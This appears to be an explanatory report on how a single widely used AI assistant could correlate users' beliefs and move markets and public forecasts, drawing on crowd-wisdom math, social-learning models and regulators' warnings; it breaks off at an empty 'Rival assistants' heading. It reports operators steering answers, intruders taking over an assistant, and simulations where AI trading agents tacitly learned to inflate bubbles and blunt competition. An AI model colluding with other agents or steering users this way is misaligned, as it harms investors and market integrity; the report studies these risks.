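# When one AI assistant moves many people's beliefs: markets, public forecasts and possible rules

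## How one source can move many people's beliefs

In January 2021 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, changed his Twitter profile description to "#bitcoin". Within a few hours the price of Bitcoin rose from about $32,000 to $38,000, adding about $111 billion to its market value. The new description contained no argument or forecast. Ante adds in *The ‘Musk Effect’ in cryptocurrency markets* that the public did not yet know that Tesla had put a substantial sum into Bitcoin, and that outsiders cannot tell how far Musk meant such messages to move prices.

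Musk's word was a public signal, meaning information that everyone receives and knows others receive too, so even a trader who thought Musk's opinion of Bitcoin was worthless could sensibly buy, expecting others to buy. The exact minute it appeared was also known, so anyone could later compare the price before and after.

In this report, an AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot open to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest of these, each in private conversations, and one company controls what it tells them all. That company, or the person directing it, is the operator. A user who asks whether Bitcoin is a good buy does not see what the assistant told anyone else, and users get their answers at different times. Any effect on prices would probably build up slowly, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it began or trace it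 to the assistant.

The question is how far such an assistant can shift a collective belief, meaning what a group as a whole expects, as shown by a market price, a poll or an averaged forecast. In markets, the usual worry is herding, when many investors trade the same way at the same time because they imitate one another or share a source. Musk's audience could do both. People who consult an assistant in private mostly cannot see what the others do, so herding among them would have to come from the shared source.

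### Why crowds are often right, and what spoils them

A group's collective belief is often more accurate than most of its members' individual beliefs. In the best-known example, the English statistician Francis Galton examined visitors' guesses of an ox's weight at a county fair and found that the median was closer to the truth than most of the guesses. Some visitors had guessed too high and others too low, for unrelated reasons, so their errors largely cancelled out. Prices benefit from a similar effect because each trade reflects a little of what the buyer and seller know, but people who stake more money have more influence on the price.

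The cancelling works only while the reasons stay unrelated. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each has a typical error of s (strictly, the standard deviation of the error), and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 when one person's mistake gives no clue to another's and 1 when everybody makes the same mistake. To get the variance of the average, add up every variance and covariance and divide by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², which gives

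variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies this formula to panels of evaluators and concludes that averaging removes the noise but leaves the error the evaluators share.

When 1,000 people each estimate the chance of a recession and are typically off by 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 0.3 points if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the average is typically off by about 4.5 points, some fourteen times as much. Adding another million people with the same correlation would barely help, because the typical error can't fall below 10 × √0.2, which is also about 4.5 points.

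The effective number of independent estimates is n/(1+(n−1)r), where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. An independent crowd of that size would have an equally accurate average. For the 1,000 people above, the number is about five. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the same expression, shows that it can never exceed 1/r, and cautions that it describes averages and does not carry over directly to majority votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine separate AI models judged the same set of items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. This suggests that people who consult different assistants may still share some mistakes.

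Modest copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose everyone gives two-thirds of the weight to their own estimate and one-third to the assistant's, and each of these estimates is typically 10 points off, independently of the others. Each person's typical error then falls from 10 points to about 7.5. But any two people's errors now have a correlation of 0.2, and the average of the 1,000 people's estimates is typically 3.3 points off, compared with 0.3 without the assistant. So an assistant can improve each user's judgment and still make the collective belief worse. The one-third is the assistant's influence weight, the share of the group's final belief that traces back to one source. This calculation assumes that the assistant gives everyone the same answer. Real assistants vary their answers with the user and the wording of the question, which lowers the correlation.

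It also assumes that people were independent before the assistant came along, but they already read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks. They can also share a bias, a tendency to err in one direction, which averaging does not remove. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) therefore models crowds whose members may be both biased and correlated, and scores them by their average squared error. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) recounts three experiments in which crowds estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd averages missed by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, while the best individual guesses missed by 2% or less. This comparison is harsh on the crowds, because nobody knows beforehand who the best guesser will be. Reia and Fontanari argue in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) that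 real crowds have only a moderate advantage over their members.

If the sceptics are right, an assistant would reduce accuracy less. Suppose the 1,000 forecasters' errors already had a correlation of 0.1 before anyone consulted a chatbot. Their average would typically have been 3.2 points off, and raising the correlation to 0.2 would make it 4.5 points off. That is a much smaller increase than the one from 0.3 points. Any estimate of the harm therefore has to account for how people formed their views before they used the assistant.

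### How many people consult an assistant

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February, according to the Russian news agency Prime's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers that counted accounts and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

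*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at about a quarter, while Grok and Claude are each used by roughly one in ten or fewer. About four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, but only 13% get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so some people who never use a chatbot still read AI-written answers.

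Survey estimates of how many people use AI for money matters range from 14% to about 80%. Much of the spread comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use. At the low end, YouGov asked Americans who invest without a current adviser whether they learn about investments from AI. A Gallup poll asked people where they had sought financial guidance in the past year (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*; sample details in The Commercial Record, 2026). *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers ordinary bank customers.

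The broker eToro asked investors whether they use AI tools to pick or alter their holdings. *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (eToro, 2025) reports the results for 13 countries, and *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (eToro, 2025) reports those for the United States. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), an academic survey, found much wider use, mainly for gathering and interpreting information. The highest figure comes from the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which covers adults up to 40, including some who have not yet bought an investment.

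| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 854 US investors without a current adviser, June 2026 | Learning about products or strategies | 14% |
| Mills | Those who handle some personal finance, among 5,026 UK account holders, April 2026 | Help with personal finance | 16% (20% of those reviewing investments) |
| Kemp | Those who sought financial guidance in the past year, among 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, March–April 2026 | Seeking financial guidance | 18% |
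| eToro | 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, August 2025 | Picking or altering investments | 19% |
| eToro, US part | 1,000 US retail investors, August 2025 | Picking or altering investments | 30% |
| Blankespoor and colleagues | 2,175 retail investors, paper of December 2024 | Processing financial information | Nearly half |
| FCA | 666 UK adults aged 18–40 who own or would consider investments, July 2026 | Any past help with investing | About 80% |

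Headline survey figures can make AI use look more common than it is. The American eToro release opens with 58% of investors "adopting" AI tools, but only 30% use them and the other 28% are open to the idea. Kemp's 18% excludes the quarter of Americans who sought no guidance, so it comes to about 13 or 14% of all adults. Evidence of actual behaviour is scarcer than survey answers, but researchers writing for HEC Paris studied more than 1.7 million stock-related queries that users had submitted to one large Chinese AI platform.

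People who consult an assistant also don't necessarily believe it. Only 3% of the Americans in Kemp's poll have a great deal of confidence in AI as a source of financial expertise. Among the British account holders in Mills's study, 26% agree that tools such as ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagree. The younger group in the FCA's research is more trusting, and 38% of them think it is fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone.

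The spread in these figures affects how far off the average forecast is. If only the forecasters who consult the assistant have errors that correlate at 0.2, and the others err independently, the average of all 1,000 forecasts is typically off by about 0.7 points when 14% consult it and 3.6 points when 80% do. The effect on a market is harder to estimate, because a few large investors can outweigh thousands of small ones and most of these surveys count people regardless of how much they invest.

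### Honest error, steering and takeover

An assistant could mislead many people in three distinct ways, and arguments about the risk often go wrong because people confuse one with another.

A shared honest error is a mistake that many people take from the same assistant without anyone intending it. For example, an assistant might put the chance of a recession too low because its training material is out of date. The operator does not know this, nobody has planned to profit from it, and the estimate could as easily have been too high. The averaging formula describes this case.

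Steering is an operator's decision to tilt the answers in a chosen direction, perhaps towards a security it holds, an advertiser that pays it or a policy it favours. With an influence weight of one-third, a tilt of 15 points moves the group's average by 5 points, whatever the group's size. The operator also knows about the tilt beforehand and can trade on it. Operators have commercial motives to steer, though this doesn't prove that any of them has done so. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts revenue from advertising in ChatGPT at an annual rate of $1 billion, and Mills expects that whoever owns the AI layer between consumers and financial firms may influence which products people see and how the choices are ranked.

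In a takeover, an outsider gains control of what the assistant tells people, for instance by breaking into the operator's systems or using stolen staff credentials. The operator is also a victim. An outsider who wants to profit from a price movement may need control for only a few hours. The assistant's long record of accurate answers would make the false ones more persuasive.

A user may be unable to tell whether a wrong answer comes from an honest error, an operator who intended it, or an intruder who tampered with the assistant, because the assistant's tone is the same in all three cases. The three problems need largely different remedies. Better testing reduces honest errors but does not stop an operator from skewing answers on purpose, and a duty to disclose financial interests does not stop an intruder.

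People disagree about the risk and fall roughly into three camps. One regards a shared assistant as a systemic risk even when it is run honestly, because so many people receive the same mistake together that their errors no longer cancel out. Another expects markets and competition to limit the effect, since informed traders can profit by correcting a mistaken price and users can turn to rival assistants and other sources. The third is concerned with who controls the assistant, because an operator or an intruder can choose the direction and timing of its errors.

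## The view that a shared assistant is a systemic risk

A risk is systemic when it could cause losses to so many people or firms at once that the rest of the system cannot absorb them. People who see a shared assistant as this kind of risk can still accept that its answers are better than most users' own guesses.

If 1,000 lenders each judge every year whether a recession is coming, and each gets it badly wrong one year in ten for reasons unrelated to the others, about 100 will be wrong in a typical year and hardly ever more than 130. If they all switch to an assistant that is wrong only one year in a hundred, the average number of mistakes falls to 10 a year. But in the year the assistant is wrong, all 1,000 lenders are wrong, and many could fail together. A regulator therefore has good reason to worry, even though each lender has good reason to switch because its own mistakes become ten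 times rarer.

### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial regulators have described this kind of failure for some time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 gives the example of a weakness common to widely used AI models, which could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, misprice loans and lend to the wrong borrowers. In July 2026 Mills told the FCA that reliance on similar models, data and suppliers could produce "correlated behaviour, herding, opacity and common points of failure". A change to one popular model could also quickly affect many firms.

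More recent warnings focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as trading as well as answering questions. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech given in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents reacting alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". In November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described developments in AI as "contributing to deeper interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and that harm could follow even when every system works as intended.

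Authorities elsewhere have raised similar concerns. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the case of traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. Canadian securities regulators think heavy reliance on a few models could worsen volatility and make assets harder to trade, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) collected market participants' views in 2024 on the risks of large-scale AI adoption and listed "herding and market concentration" among the answers.

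These warnings are weaker evidence about public chatbots than their number suggests, because nearly all concern software inside financial firms and none reports that a chatbot has destabilised a market. Breeden wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2026 (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*) that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. Business Quarter reports that in November the Bank's committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA released in October, 80% of responding firms used agents to support decisions that humans still controlled, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The 80% are more relevant here, because an employee who reads an AI recommendation and then decides is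 in much the same position as a chatbot user.

Not every authority ranks shared error as its top concern. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a letter from its chair to the G20's finance ministers. On AI, the chair stressed cyber risk. The chair also expressed concern about investors' growing use of borrowed money. A lack of evidence may be part of the reason shared error gets less emphasis. In October 2025 the FSB had called market correlations "particularly difficult to monitor", because data are scarce and AI systems are opaque and keep changing. The case against a shared public assistant still rests mostly on theory, though the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets, partly to find out what would make AI traders herd.

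### How a small weight becomes a large influence

In the previous section's calculations, people consulted the assistant once and then gave their estimate. In practice they also talk to one another and may consult the assistant again. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out what happens when people keep averaging other people's opinions.

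Everyone in the model starts with an independent estimate of some true value. The estimates are noisy but right on average. In each round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, which may include their own. The weights never change. If opinions can travel from anyone to anyone else, and a technical condition rules out endless oscillation, everyone ends up with the same belief. That belief is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weight on each person's estimate is that person's influence weight.

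Golub and Jackson proved that a large society reaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero as the society grows. The independent errors then cancel, but if anyone keeps a fixed share of the influence, that person's error stays in the final belief however many others join.

To put an assistant into this model, let each person give weight w to the assistant and the rest to the crowd's average opinion. The assistant gives weight v to the crowd, because its operator trains it on what people write, and the rest to its own previous answer. Anyone's influence equals the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives them. If s is the assistant's influence weight, the crowd's is 1 − s, and so

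s = w(1 − s) + (1 − v)s, which gives s = w/(w + v)

The assistant's influence weight does not depend on the size of the population. With w = v = 0.1, it is one-half, even though nobody gives the assistant more than a tenth of the weight in any round. If the assistant's first estimate is 10 percentage points too high and the crowd's own errors cancel, everybody ends up 5 points too high, whether the country has a million people or a billion. If v = 0, so that the assistant gives the crowd's beliefs no weight, its influence weight is 1. Everybody eventually believes the assistant's first estimate, and the crowd's own information is lost.

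The assistant's influence grows because people repeat its view to one another. A friend who repeats what a chatbot said sounds like a second source, and the people in this model do not correct for the repetition. When w = v = 0.1, the assistant accounts for 10% of the crowd's average belief after one round and about 45% after ten. If w stays at 0.1 but v = 0, its share after ten rounds is about 65%.

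A larger population does not reduce the assistant's influence, because attention is so uneven. If a billion people each give the assistant a weight of 0.1, it receives a total weight of 100 million, while the weight it gives all of them together cannot exceed 1. Golub and Jackson identify this kind of imbalance as one of the patterns that can stop a society from reaching the truth. The imbalance would remain even if the assistant were extremely responsive. With w = 0.1 and v = 1, the assistant drops its own view after the first round and then repeats the crowd's average, yet its opening estimate still makes up 9% of the final belief.

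The value of v could also fall over time. If half of an operator's training text repeats the assistant's earlier answers, a nominal v of 0.1 amounts to only 0.05 of fresh opinion from the crowd, and the assistant's influence weight rises from one-half to two-thirds.

On this view, replacing the single assistant with a handful would not help much either. Golub and Jackson show that learning also fails when a small, fixed number of sources keep getting some attention from everybody, even if that attention is indirect. Someone who never uses a chatbot but listens to friends who do is giving it indirect attention. If only half the population in the example consults the assistant, and everyone also listens to everyone else equally, the assistant's influence weight falls from one-half to one-third.

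Rival assistants reduce the damage if they make different mistakes. A single assistant that is typically 10 points off would leave the final belief typically 5 points off. Five equally influential assistants, each with the same typical error but making independent errors, would leave it typically 2.2 points off. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found for nine models, the figure would be 3.6 points.

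### Why rational people can overweight a public source

Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) showed that even perfectly rational people can give a shared source more weight than its accuracy deserves. Careful investors may therefore do this too, not only naive people like those in Golub and Jackson's model.

Each person in their model has a private estimate of some true value and sees a public signal about it. They want to act in line with the truth, but they also want to be close to what everyone else does. A trader who plans to sell a share next week cares about what it is worth and also about what other people will think it is worth. Morris and Shin write r for the strength of this coordination motive, which runs from 0 for people who care only about the truth to nearly 1 for people who care almost entirely about matching others. They measure how good a source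 is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision a and each private estimate has precision b, then

weight on the public signal = a/(a + b(1 − r))

With a = 1, b = 4 and r = 0.75, the weight is 0.5. Someone who cared only about accuracy would use a/(a + b), which is 0.2.

Traders give the public source extra weight because they are guessing at one another's guesses. Suppose a share is worth $100 according to the public source and $110 according to a trader's own research. Combining the two, the trader's best estimate is $108. The other traders have also seen the $100 figure, so the trader expects their average estimate to be lower, at $106.40. The trader thinks they, in turn, expect one another's estimates to average about $105.10. Each further step brings the figure closer to $100, because the public source is the only thing that everyone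 knows everyone else has seen. The trader ends up acting as though the share were worth $105.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose that the public source is typically $10 off and each trader's own research is typically $5 off, which makes the research four times as precise. The size of the typical errors depends on whether there is a public source and on what the traders want:

| Situation | Typical error of one trader | Typical error of the average of a very large group |
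|---|---|---|
| No public source | $5.00 | Close to zero |
| Public source, traders care only about accuracy | $4.50 | $2.00 |
| Public source, traders also want to match others (r = 0.75) | $5.60 | $5.00 |

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that people had misread the paper as an argument against openness. Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close individual actions are to the truth. By that measure, making the public source slightly more precise does harm only if private information is more than 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)] times as precise as the public source. This threshold is lowest when r = 0.75, where it equals eight. Svensson thought it unlikely that private information would be that much more precise than what a central bank publishes. In the trading example it is only four times as precise, so improving the public source would help even though traders give that source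 too much weight.

Svensson's threshold applies to small improvements in an existing source, not to removing the source altogether. In the table, the individual traders do slightly better without the source, at $5.00 against $5.60 with it. Under the model's equations, they do equally well with or without the source when its precision is (2r − 1)b, which is half the precision of private research when r = 0.75. An assistant at least as accurate as its users' own research would therefore leave them better off than having no assistant, whatever the value of r. Many ordinary investors do little research, so a good assistant would probably meet this condition.

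Anyone who worries about systemic risk can accept Svensson's arithmetic and still object to the public signal's effect on the group's average, which is what matters for a market price or a public forecast. Morris and Shin also consider an authority that cares only about how close the average action is to the truth. In a large population, it would want people to put almost no weight on the public signal, because averaging cancels private errors but not the error in the public signal. With 1,000 traders and the precisions above, the ideal weight is about 0.025%, compared with the 50% that the traders choose. Morris and Shin call this example rather simplistic, because real people's private information usually comes partly from the same sources.

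People who give their own research less weight may also gradually spend less money and time on it, because it is worth less to them. Suppose the traders in the example cut back until their own estimates are typically $10 off, no better than the public source. Their weight on the public source then rises from 50% to 80%, and the group's average estimate is typically $8 off.

Laboratory evidence supports the direction of Morris and Shin's predictions but not their size. *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014) reports an experiment in Lyon in which 108 participants, mainly students, played in groups of six. Each participant estimated a hidden number from a private clue and a public one, then chose a second number. That second number earned more the closer it was to both the hidden number and the other players' choices.

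When the clues were equally precise, participants gave the public clue 51% of the weight in their own estimates, almost exactly the ideal 50%. They gave it 72% when it was more precise and 36% when it was less precise, although the best weights would have been about 90% and 10%. Wanting to match others raised the weights, but by less than the theory predicts. When the public clue was poor and the incentive to match was strong, most groups still gave it between half and four-fifths of the weight, while the theory predicts about two-fifths.

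Cornand and Baeriswyl conclude that misjudging how reliable a source is matters more than the wish to match other people. If chatbot users behave the same way, a mediocre assistant will influence them too much and an excellent one too little. The experimenters told participants how precise each clue was, an advantage that chatbot users don't have.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

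In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm may be more accurate than either firm's evaluators, and each firm may be right to prefer it. Even then, the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on people, without any unusual shock or breakdown.

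A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. There are three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. A firm's own recruiters rank the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant then depends on what both firms do:

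| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| This firm uses its own recruiters | 40.5% | 44% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 88% to 85%. Two independent teams of recruiters have two chances to notice the excellent applicant, but when both firms work from the same list, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake unless the algorithm ranked the excellent applicant second.

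So users may not protect the group even if each of them tests several sources and chooses the most accurate. But the paradox holds only over a limited range. If the algorithm ranked the excellent applicant first 80% of the time and second 10%, the two firms would hire that applicant 90% of the time and would be better off sharing it. The result also concerns people who choose from the same limited pool, so it fits investors looking for the one undervalued share in an industry better than it fits people who want to know whether a recession is likely.

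### Where the models fit an assistant poorly

Because an assistant answers in private, its answers are not public signals in Morris and Shin's full sense. If traders treated the assistant's answer as one more piece of private evidence, their weight on it in the share example would fall from 50% back to 20%. The actual weight is probably somewhere between the two, because people who know how popular ChatGPT is can guess that many others have asked it the same question. Golub and Jackson's result holds even if people don't know that their friends consult the same source.

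Variation in real assistants' answers reduces the error in people's average forecast less than one might expect. In the previous section, when 1,000 people gave an identical answer one-third of the weight, their average was typically 3.3 points off. If only half of the variance in the assistant's errors were common to all users, the average would still be about 2.4 points off. Researchers can measure how similar the answers are in practice, for instance by comparing the forecasts of different models.

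Surveys show that many people do not believe what a chatbot tells them about money, and this distrust lowers w. If w falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while v stays at 0.1, the assistant's influence weight falls from one-half to about 9%. But the weight depends on the ratio of w to v, so if v is also 0.01, it returns to one-half. The influence then takes much longer to build, and after ten rounds the assistant still accounts for less than a tenth of the crowd's belief. Surveys of trust can't establish how much influence the assistant has, because people may act on advice they say they doubt. Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to look for effects on trading itself.

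Golub and Jackson's model assumes that people get one estimate at the start and then learn only from one another, which seems to be its least realistic assumption. They call the model rigid because nobody in it changes how much they trust others. In reality, people can check forecasts against company earnings and whether a recession happens. A user who has lost money on an assistant's advice may stop listening to it, and an operator that notices an error can correct it for everyone at once. Shared errors are therefore likely to last longest on questions that take years to resolve, such as the long-run return on shares or the effects of a new technology.

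## The view that markets and competition limit the effect

A wrong price differs from other wrong beliefs because people can make money by correcting it. Suppose an assistant convinces its users that a share worth $100 is worth $110, and their buying raises the price to $110. Traders who know the share is overpriced can borrow shares, sell them at $110 and buy them back more cheaply later, and their selling helps bring the price down. People who expect an assistant to do little lasting harm rely mainly on this mechanism. They add that users get different answers and can switch to a rival assistant, and that many users relied on something worse before.

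The best-known holders of this view argue about AI regulation in general more than about shared chatbots. The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, said on a Cato Institute podcast that anyone who wants to regulate AI should first document a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it, and also consider how regulators fail. Cochrane added that early aircraft were dangerous too, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. An earlier Cochrane essay, summarised by the research institute Stanford HAI, argued that free competition would deal with AI's ill effects as it had with those of earlier technologies. Two American securities regulators, Paul Atkins and Hester Peirce, have made the legal case for restraint.

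### How traders correct a wrong price

In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked why anyone would pay for research if prices already reflected everything worth knowing. In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn something about what a risky asset will return. The others look only at its price, which is an imperfect guide because random changes in supply, or noise, move it too. When few traders do research, the price reveals little and those few earn a lot at the others' expense, so more people take it up. When many do it, the price gives away most of what they have learned, and some stop. The numbers settle where both groups are equally well off, and then

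informativeness of the price = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

The left side is the share of the price's variation that reflects what the researchers know. On the right, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the quality of the research, meaning the variance in returns that it explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained.

The formula has no term for noise. If the noise doubles, twice as many traders do research, and the price stays exactly as informative. On this view, an assistant's mistakes are more noise for professionals to profit from. In the model, research also earns more when other people give it up, which counters the worry that people who trust a shared source will stop doing their own. If the assistant makes research cheaper, prices become more informative. With n = 1 and a cost that makes the price 90% informative, halving the cost raises that figure to about 95%.

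The protection has limits even within the model. Once every trader does research, nobody is left to join in, so extra noise makes prices less informative. The problem is bigger if the professionals use the same assistant, or models with the same flaws, because their research then contains the same mistake. If n falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the price becomes 80% informative instead of 90%, and the information it reveals is worse. Adding researchers can't fix this if they all buy the same flawed information.

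Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, directly tested how well traders correct errors in public forecasts. They studied 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. In each market they randomly bet yes, bet no or did nothing, and each bet moved the probability by 5 percentage points. Other traders undid part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly. But after 60 days prices were still higher where the researchers had bet yes and lower where they had bet no. A follow-up in markets whose currency people could redeem for dollars gave similar results.

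Markets with more traders resisted the bets better, as did those with a duplicate on another platform, which gave traders a second estimate to compare. This suggests that a big stock market would correct an error faster than Manifold, which had around 10,000 active users at the time. In an older racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of the bets vanished within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter had cancelled them after about 12 minutes. However, the Manifold bets were single random shocks with no argument behind them, whereas an assistant can keep giving the same wrong answer, with reasons, to new users every day.

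### When traders run short of money

Arbitrageurs are traders who bet that a wrong price will return to its proper level, and most of them use other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of two nearly identical German bond futures, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits a total of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must immediately find another 5,000 marks, even though the wider price gap makes the bet more attractive. Clients who see only the loss may withdraw their money.

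In an invented example based on their model, pessimistic investors would push a share worth $100 down to $70, but arbitrageurs with $20 for every share in existence spend all of it and hold the price at $90. The pessimism then deepens, and the price would fall to $60 without arbitrageurs, or to $80 if they still had $20 per share. But they have lost money on their first purchase, and if clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost, only $12 per share remains and the price falls to $72. The share is now underpriced by $28 instead of $10, and the arbitrageurs, who know it is underpriced, have 40% less to spend. An AI assistant could produce this pattern if it kept persuading more users of the same mistake.

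*Slow Moving Capital* describes an episode in which price gaps stayed wide for several months after the market had rebounded, probably because investors had withdrawn capital from the arbitrageurs who would normally close them. Arbitrageurs can prepare for such withdrawals by arranging their funding in advance. In *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar allow for this and find that some arbitrageurs always obtain funding, while others obtain it only when information is good. So the correction of prices may weaken in a crisis without stopping.

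### When traders gain by joining the crowd

Arbitrageurs with plenty of money may still prefer not to correct a pricing error. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) considers a market in which some investors buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. Speculators who expect these trend-followers to buy tomorrow push the price up to $108 today. The trend-followers then push it to $112, and the speculators sell to them before it drops back. In such a market, adding rational speculators can make prices more volatile.

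*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same result for AI agents that learn to trade on an automated exchange. But the result depends on the model's details. *The economics of rational speculation in the presence of positive feedback trading* (Arnold and Brunner, 2015) finds that rational speculation can steady prices again when the model includes more trading dates and another piece of news.

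Work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggests that AI traders could learn to exploit trend-followers without being told to. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) models a market with trend-followers, arbitrageurs with limited capital, and a few well-informed speculators. The speculators can profit by buying heavily together on good news, driving the price above the asset's value, and then selling together. This coordination is difficult because each speculator wants to sell before the others once the bubble is large, and because the others can hardly punish whoever stopped cooperating if no large bubble forms.

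In the simulations, AI programs played the speculators. They learned by trial and error and could plan ahead, but they could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. When trend-following was strong, they settled on creating bubbles and profiting from them, following rules that tied their behaviour to price thresholds. Their coordinated selling at the end produced a "crash-like reversal", in the words of *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a slide presentation of this research by one of Dou's co-authors. Goldstein notes that simpler programs, which only react to past results, behaved differently.

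A companion study by the same team is more directly relevant to Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, which depends on informed traders competing. In that study, the AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. When the market had little noise, they held back because aggressive trading set off retaliation by the others. When it had a lot of noise, a few bad results led them to abandon aggressive strategies altogether. At intermediate levels of noise, they competed normally.

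Goldstein considers these results quite credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike people, behave the same in an experiment as outside it. But the market was artificial, and the researchers assumed that it contained trend-followers. Chatbot users would resemble those trend-followers only if assistants tended to recommend whatever had recently gone up. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. The AI traders in its experiments showed human habits such as extrapolating from recent prices, and they acted on their expectations more consistently than human investors do. Changing the AI traders' instructions changed these habits, so operators could probably reduce the problem.

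Professionals can also ask a public assistant the same questions as everyone else and learn roughly what it is telling other users. If they expect those users to buy over the next few weeks, they may profit more from buying first than from betting against them.

### Different users get different answers

A retired person who needs income and a 25-year-old saving for a house should get different advice, so their trades may partly cancel out. But different advice can still contain the same error. A common textbook rule calculates the proportion of savings to hold in shares by dividing the return that shares are expected to earn above cash by the investor's risk aversion times the variance of returns. With an expected extra return of 4% and a yearly standard deviation of 20%, a cautious investor (risk aversion 4) should hold 25% in shares and a bolder one (risk aversion 2) should hold 50%. If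 the assistant overestimates the extra return by one percentage point, it will recommend about 31% and 62.5%, which are still very different but both a quarter too high.

*Ex Machina*, a paper on AI and financial stability, offers more support for this part of the view. It simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw early from a fund. Each withdrawal makes staying less attractive for the rest. Simple trial-and-error programs tended to withdraw together and too soon. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, stayed closer to the choices economic theory recommends, and differences in their beliefs made them less coordinated. In an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the researchers called language models "the safer choice" for financial stability.

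But answers may vary for bad reasons. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed AI models pictures unrelated to an investment, then asked them to choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful pictures raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good. Such errors would cancel out across users whose moods and circumstances were unrelated, but not during a boom if most users gave the assistant cheerful material.

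### Rival assistants

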